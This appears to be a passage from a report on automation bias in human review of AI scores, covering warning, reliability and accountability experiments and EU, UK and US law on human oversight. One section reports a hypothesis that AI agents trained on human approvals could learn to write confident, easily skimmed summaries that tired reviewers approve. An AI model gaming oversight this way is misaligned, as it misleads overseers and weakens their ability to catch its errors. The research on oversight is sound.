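Telling people that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, tested such warnings in three experiments on an invented disease. Participants, none recruited as clinicians, classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative by whether most cells were dark or light. The AI gave 60 recommendations, of which ten were wrong, always on samples with the same 60–40 split. Participants then continued without the AI.

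The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 online participants) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
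| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 online participants) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. The first experiment supports this only weakly, because the groups that read "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that saw no message, and it appeared only in the later part of the assisted phase.

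The third experiment repeated the second's general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, but this time the warning did not significantly reduce errors while the AI was on. Warned participants made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had worked alone, whereas the unwarned group did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning stopped people from absorbing the AI's bias. That may be right, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

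More than 80 percent of the participants who used the AI in the third experiment reported noticing errors, whether or not they had been warned. On average, they put its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true 17 percent. They still followed it on a task they could do almost perfectly alone, so ignorance of its mistakes was probably not the main problem.

Longer training may do more than a sentence on a screen, but there is little evidence for this. In a 2000 experiment with the simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course on AI, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

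### Information about reliability

A reliability figure for each case might tell a reviewer which outputs to doubt, which a general warning doesn't do. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of figure on 272 American adults, who read short census profiles and guessed whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 80 percent of the people profiled, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been correct.

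| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

To produce the last kind of figure, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. It grouped people with similar characteristics, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about each person's group. A child welfare agency could do the same, for instance by showing that the model's high scores have been right less often for families with a single old referral.

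The overall accuracy figure made people follow the AI more but did not significantly improve their decisions. The two case-by-case figures improved decisions by similar amounts, equivalent to one or two more correct answers out of 40 than people gave without AI.

Both figures shifted participants' errors toward the cases where the figure itself was misleading. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, the odds that a participant would follow the wrong prediction were 39 percent lower with the confidence figure than with the prediction alone, and 45 percent lower with the figure for similar people. When the figure was high, the odds were 2.8 times as great with the confidence figure and 1.9 times as great with the figure for similar people.

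*Beyond Confidence Scores* by Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), a later article about the same experiment, recommends that designers of medical software use the figure for similar cases and describes it as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original data do not support that description. In those cases, participants did worse with the figure than without it, and its advantage over a plain confidence score was not statistically significant. None of the participants were working as clinicians.

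How well an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones may matter more than how accurate the AI is. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants each received advice from one of five simulated AIs. Four of the AIs were right 66 percent of the time but differed in how informative their stated confidence was. Participants did better when it was more informative, and their average accuracy in these four groups ranged from 67 to 78 percent. The fifth AI was right only 55 percent of the time, but participants who used it also averaged 78 percent. An earlier experiment, *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), found a smaller improvement from showing people how uncertain a prediction was.

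An agency considering such figures should first check how often its model makes wrong predictions with high confidence. If this is rare, the figures should help. But if the model's confidence is highest for a group of families whose records are misleading, the figures will make staff less likely to question the predictions that most need checking.

### Explanations

Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it much easier to check an AI's answer than to work it out from scratch. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showed this in experiments where people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. With hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI showed how it had reached its answer, because checking a route is quicker than finding one. With easier mazes, the explanations made no difference, because people could easily check the answer without them.

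Most explanations of risk scores and diagnoses are less useful. A supervisor who reads that a score is high because of "prior referrals, parental age and benefit history" cannot tell whether the child is in danger. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), explanations did not make people substantially more accurate than the prediction alone did. Image explanations, such as the heatmaps in the respiratory failure experiment, have been no better at exposing errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed heatmaps and AI diagnoses to 94 radiographers and students. This feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

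An explanation can increase over-reliance when it makes the advice more persuasive without making it easier to check. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives preliminary evidence of this. It tested adding a predicted outcome to the AI's recommendation, which sounds like a reason but which nobody can verify at the time. When the AI added this prediction, people seemed to override fewer wrong recommendations, and they caught only 29 percent of them.

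For a welfare office, the best explanation of a score is probably a link to the few records that contributed most to it. A supervisor who opens them may find within a minute that two of three referrals concern another family with the same surname.

### Accountability declared in advance

People may check more carefully if they know they will have to justify their decisions. In the accountability experiment mentioned earlier (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students doing the flying task made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or accuracy.

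The result did not fully carry over to professionals. In the 1998 simulator study of 25 airline pilots, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, perhaps because most professional pilots already expect someone to scrutinise their mistakes. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

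The kind of accountability also matters. In a 1999 review of research on judgment in general, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to be asked how they decided, not just how things turned out. The Polish job centre staff who feared having to answer to a supervisor, by contrast, could guess that accepting the computer's profile was the safe answer.

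An agency could instead announce that it will randomly select a few files each month, both accepted and overridden, and ask the reviewers what evidence they looked at. This takes little time, but it will backfire if managers ask only about overrides, or only about cases that ended badly.

### A second reviewer

In the 2000 experiment that tested training, Skitka and colleagues also compared people working alone with two-person crews. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. In theory, adding a second reviewer works well if the two judge independently.

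One reason may be that each person relies on the other. Dietlind Helene Cymek (2018) found that people checked an automated system less when they believed that a partner was also monitoring it. This can make two reviewers worse than one. The reviewer in the earlier example confirms 20 percent of false warnings when really judging them. Two such reviewers working independently would both confirm 4 percent. But if each trusts the other enough to confirm half of the cases without reading them, each confirms 60 percent of false warnings, and both confirm 36 percent.

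The child protection teams in Colorado did well with a risk score, but nobody compared them with single workers, so their success does not show that discussion prevents automation bias. For an agency that can afford a second review, the safest arrangement is to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. A far cheaper option than reviewing every case twice is to double-review a random sample without telling the first reviewer which cases are in it. This gives up some protection in the other cases, but the first reviewer cannot pick out cases in which to relax.

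### Planted test cases

Airports use planted cases to keep baggage screeners alert. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. If the screener misses it, the software immediately points it out. Managers can see how many planted threats each screener finds.

The practice addresses a known weakness in how people search for rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one in 100 did, they missed 30 percent. In later work, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets after the targets became rare again.

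This suggests that welfare agencies should plant some of their test cases among the files that the model has not flagged. In the earlier example, three-quarters of the warnings were false, so reviewers already saw many of these errors. But only about one unflagged file in 234 was a real case that the model had missed. Adding one planted case for every 50 unflagged files would make missed cases five to six times as common.

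Planted errors can measure automation bias, but it is less certain whether they also reduce it. The closest early test is a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, in which 24 people used a decision aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always completely. The experiment was small, and the researchers planted the errors in training, not in everyday work.

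Planting test cases is also harder in a welfare office than in an airport. A fake file needs a plausible history, and a reviewer who phones the child's teacher will discover that the child doesn't exist. The agency would have to use altered copies of old cases, answer the phone calls itself, and make sure nobody acts on the result. At three hours per review, 30 planted warnings a year would take 90 hours of staff time away from real families. Staff may resent the tests if managers use them to punish individuals, and they may start looking for signs of a fake instead of signs of danger.

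### AI agents and the wearing down of reviewers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can review them. It also keeps asking for permission, so people stop reading what they approve. With less practice at the underlying task, they become worse at spotting mistakes. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve even more readily.

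Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study in which Polish endoscopists found fewer growths after their centres introduced AI is consistent with the claim about skills, although it was not randomised. But much of the research concerns people who use AI to do their own work, so it is weaker evidence about people whose job is to check the AI. These reviewers might keep their skills if they regularly worked cases unaided.

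The last step is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop "potential" and present no case in which fatigued approvals changed an agent's behaviour in this way. It is plausible because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer models that agree with them.

They propose breaks, job rotation, regular practice without AI, planted errors, and software that detects when reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant. They did not test these remedies together, and they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. They also recommend that people record their own decision before seeing the agent's, which they say prevents anchoring on its answer. The heart-sound trial, published three months later, gives reason to doubt that recording a decision first will be enough.

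The table lists the most informative test of each remedy. None of these experiments tested a remedy on officials making real legal transfers.

| Remedy | Strongest test | Effect | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Schlicker and colleagues | No overall gain; 52% correct against 65% when the AI was always wrong | 48 doctors and final-year medical students |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking for advice | Buçinca and colleagues | 27% correct against 8% when the AI was wrong; no overall gain | 199 online workers |
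| General warning | Vicente and Matute, third experiment | 32% errors against 35% when the AI was wrong (not significant) | 243 online participants |
| Overall accuracy figure | Behzad and colleagues | No significant gain | 272 American adults |
| Confidence, or accuracy on similar cases | Behzad and colleagues | Gain of about 4 points over no AI; more acceptance of confident errors | The same 272 adults |
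| Explanations | Vasconcelos and colleagues | Less over-reliance when checking became cheaper | Online participants solving mazes |
| Accountability | Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Fewer omission and commission errors | Students in a simulated flying task |
| Second person | Skitka and colleagues | No reduction in either error | Two-person crews in the same kind of task |
| Errors planted in training | Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | More checking, but not always complete | 24 people in a process-control simulation |

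## What the law requires between a score and its legal effect

Legislators and courts already require a person to take part in many decisions informed by scores, but their rules differ in how much that person must do. Under some rules a signature is enough, while under others it matters whether the person could have changed the result, or ever changes results in practice.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

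Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

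A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for instance by cancelling a benefit or ending a contract. Every legal transfer has such effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

"Solely" is harder to interpret. In guidance from 2018, Europe's data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee routinely apply the software's output. They said the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

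The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. This intervention comes after the decision and only if the person asks, so it is not a confirmation step. A European government could therefore pass a law allowing automatic fraud findings like those of Michigan's MiDAS, as long as the law contained the safeguards that MiDAS lacked. The preamble adds that an automated decision "should not concern a child", but a preamble only guides interpretation and is not itself binding.

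### When the score is the decision

The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whom to lend to.

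The CJEU disagreed. It gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include calculating a probability. No human took part in the calculation, so the score was solely automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases", according to the German court that referred the case. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on the score.

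The judges were also concerned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked.

Whether a score counts as a decision under the ruling depends on how often a poor score leads to refusal, not on how often loan officers agree with scores overall. Suppose two lenders each receive 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them with poor scores, and both lend to every applicant with a good score. At the first lender, officers sign refusals for 970 of the applicants with poor scores. The score is very probably the decision there, even if the officers' contracts give them discretion. At the second, officers look at payslips and refuse only 500. They still agree with the score in 95 percent of all cases, but a poor score leads to refusal only half the time,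 so the score is much less likely to count as a decision.

The court did not say how high the refusal rate must be for the ruling to apply. It also did not ask whether the officers thought about each case, which a refusal rate can't show. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as applying even when a person has real power to decide, if the result in practice rests on the score. A lender could lower its refusal rate by granting a few loans at random, which would improve its legal position without improving its decisions.

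The ruling's reach beyond credit is uncertain. It depends on a factual finding about how banks behave, so a court would need similar evidence about other users of scores, such as employers who buy candidate rankings (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Felz, Nauwelaerts and Portnoy (2024), in *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, expect it to affect other industries. The ruling applies less naturally to a welfare agency that runs its own model, because the court was worried about a gap that arises when one party produces the score and another makes the decision. An agency that does both can't claim not to know how its score works, and the question is whether its staff do more than apply the score.

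### The proposed amendment

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, but the article has not changed. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

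Member states seem to have had doubts too. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations on a final text can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position.

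### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of AI systems and applies alongside the GDPR. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The list does not name child protection.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found almost no explanation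 in the legislative record of why it names only this one.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although these are the settings where a false match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty. The rule also lets both people rely on the same evidence, which was the weakness of Detroit's former policy on face matches.

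The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Legislators separated the AI Act amendments from the rest of the Omnibus so that they could extend this deadline before it passed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). On 7 May 2026, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on fixed new dates, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Under the agreement, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

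### Awareness and working conditions

Naming automation bias in a statute does little about its causes. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation using the system. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not how many files a supervisor gets each day, how tired the supervisor is or what happens to staff who override a score. The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include protection against automation bias, but the Act does not explicitly require it.

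Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of notification, which a paragraph in the manual would satisfy. The experiments on warnings give little reason to expect such a paragraph to help much, since people who had noticed an AI's errors kept following it. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider that never checks whether its warning works has not complied. A court could accept that reading, but a provider can fairly reply that the Act requires it only to *enable* awareness.

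Stronger measures can also cause errors. A provider worried about fines might design its screen to make users doubt every output, and they would then reject more correct ones. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate this kind of human error for the sake of human autonomy, but a wrongful refusal harms a benefit claimant no less when an official makes it than when a machine does.

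The Act lets a provider declare that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that automation bias can cause a tool that supposedly only supports a decision to determine it. This objection matters less for risk scores, because the Act does not allow the exemption for systems that profile individuals, as most models that score people do.

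The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, deals with working conditions more directly. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions that researchers had proposed for effective oversight:

- The system gives the reviewer a means to intervene and override it.
- The reviewer has the information needed to understand and evaluate the output.
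- The reviewer has agency, meaning real freedom to override when appropriate.
- The reviewer has "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to reduce the risk to the people affected.

The last two depend heavily on the employer. In Poland's job centres, some local managers discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding the unemployment profiles, even though the system allowed it. The EDPS also cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first. So even an attentive reviewer who judges independently of the software can fail to protect the applicant.

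The EDPS recommends enough time for each review, stable jobs, training that includes examples of the system failing, and regular outside audits of how much staff rely on the output. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, it wants the organisation to presume the process is automated and build its safeguards accordingly. This presumption resembles the SCHUFA ruling, but the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law, and an agency that ignores the advice breaks no rule.

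Meeting the AI Act's requirements also does not settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. An agency could buy a compliant system, train its staff about automation bias and give them full power to override its scores. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 22 could still apply if the staff followed nearly every score.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22, which had prohibited organisations from automating significant decisions except in certain cases. Since February 2026, organisations may generally automate these decisions if they tell the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

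The Act defines "solely" more clearly than the EU does. A decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

Before the Act, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out a test in its guidance on AI and data protection. Reviewers must actively check a recommendation instead of applying it routinely, and must have the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh it alongside all the available data and consider other relevant factors. A child welfare supervisor who reads the caller's account and sometimes departs from the score would pass, but one who opens only the score and clicks "agree" would fail, even with full authority to disagree.

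### Two American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules depend on the state and the type of decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of a risk score in criminal sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose method the tool's developer kept secret.

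The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must carry a written warning that the method is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, that some studies have found it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population.

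These limits are hard to enforce. A judge who has seen a high score can nearly always find other reasons for a long sentence, such as a criminal record that already raised the score, and may sincerely believe those reasons were sufficient. The ruling requires an independent review, but a judge can satisfy it by stating in writing that one took place.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows the health insurers it covers to use software to help review claims, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another suitably qualified professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. A doctor who denied claims in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, could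 not claim to have done this review. The state can also inspect the software.

The law doesn't require anyone to review the software's recommendation to approve, even if it is wrong. This is reasonable because approval harms the patient much less often than denial. The law also can't guarantee that a doctor who opens the file will judge it independently of a recommendation to deny.

### Who answers for a confirmed error

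Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that most rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests they can't do. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency facing complaints about a tool's accuracy can reply that a person always decides, and it may never have to show that the tool should be in use.

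*Loomis* fits this pattern. The court listed serious weaknesses in the score but allowed its use on the understanding that judges would keep them in mind. But Green's claim about human ability is too general. The performance of child protection workers in the Colorado trial suggests that good oversight is possible, though it should not be assumed without testing.

Green's own proposal allows for this. He would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the tool. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, although few agencies could yet meet it for child removals.

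In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame after a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled an aircraft they had seldom flown by hand at that altitude. Many accounts blamed the pilots. Elish argues that these accounts left out the automation, which had deprived the pilots of practice and then returned control to them in an emergency, as Bainbridge had warned.

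A confirmation step in an office can have the same result. A score has no professional licence that can be revoked, and its developer may be in another country, so the complaint is made against the supervisor who signed. The EDPS recommends asking why the organisation let alerts pile up, as well as why the reviewer missed one.

Requiring an agency to name the person who decided has benefits even if that person is no more accurate than the model, and this is a good reply to both critics. A family can ask the person for reasons, and an appeal judge can ask what they looked at. Michigan's claimants often had no such person to question, because a program had made the finding. A court can also set aside the person's decision if the reasons for it are bad.

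However, they do not require the reviewer to bear the cost of the error. Suppose a benefits officer confirms a false fraud warning and the agency garnishes a woman's wages. If the payslip that cleared her was in the file and the officer had an hour to read it, the officer was negligent, which is how Jovchevski and colleagues would describe weak automation bias. If the officer had two minutes, or the payslip was in another system, the agency is at fault. If the developer advertised an accuracy that it never tested on people like her, it shares the fault. The woman can't find out which happened before she sues. The fairest rule is therefore for the agency to compensate her, then recover what it can from the developer or discipline the officer if the officer was careless.

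European data protection law already comes close to this, because a person harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the organisation that controls the data. Dividing the blame between that organisation and its supplier is harder, and Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that it is still unclear how to distinguish a provider's failure to enable awareness from a deployer's failure to support its staff. In the United States, suing individuals may achieve nothing, as the MiDAS plaintiffs found when they sued two supervisors.

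### Duties that can be measured

An auditor can test some of these duties by observing what reviewers do. For others, the only evidence is a document.

| Duty | What an auditor can measure | What only paperwork can show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, after SCHUFA | How often a poor score leads to refusal | The lender's policy on exceptions |
| AI Act: awareness of automation bias | How often staff accept planted wrong outputs | Training records and instructions |
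| AI Act: power to disregard output | Whether the software accepts an override, and how often staff make one | The reviewer's formal authority |
| AI Act: two-person check | Whether two people recorded separate decisions, and how often they disagree | Their competence and training |
| UK: meaningful involvement | Time spent, files opened, decisions changed | The reviewer's authority and competence |
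| *Loomis* | Almost nothing in a single sentence | The written warning and the judge's reasons |
| California: clinician's decision | Time spent and records opened | The clinician's licence and signature |

The duty of awareness concerns a state of mind, but an agency can measure the effects of awareness. Suppose it plants 20 wrong scores and its reviewers accept 12, while colleagues who see the same files without scores make the same mistake in four. By the earlier formula, the deference rate on wrong scores is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50 percent. Training certificates for every reviewer would not outweigh that result as evidence of whether the agency had met the duty.

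Courts usually judge one case at a time, and a single decision can seldom prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that claimants will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps. An agency's records are therefore legally important, because a claimant has little to show an expert if the agency never logged when a reviewer opened a file.

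Even perfect records won't resolve some disputes, because measurement can't establish what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats it as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 percent of men's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent and the tool fails the provider's test. The employer's reviewer may still judge the selection fair, and a court applying discrimination law may agree with either the reviewer or the test. Whether the reviewer was biased towards the tool depends on which view the court accepts.

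Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the AI Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be ideal, but doubt that regulators will require anything so expensive for every high-risk system. Regulators could start with the systems that inform legal transfers, where wrongly confirming a score does the most harm.
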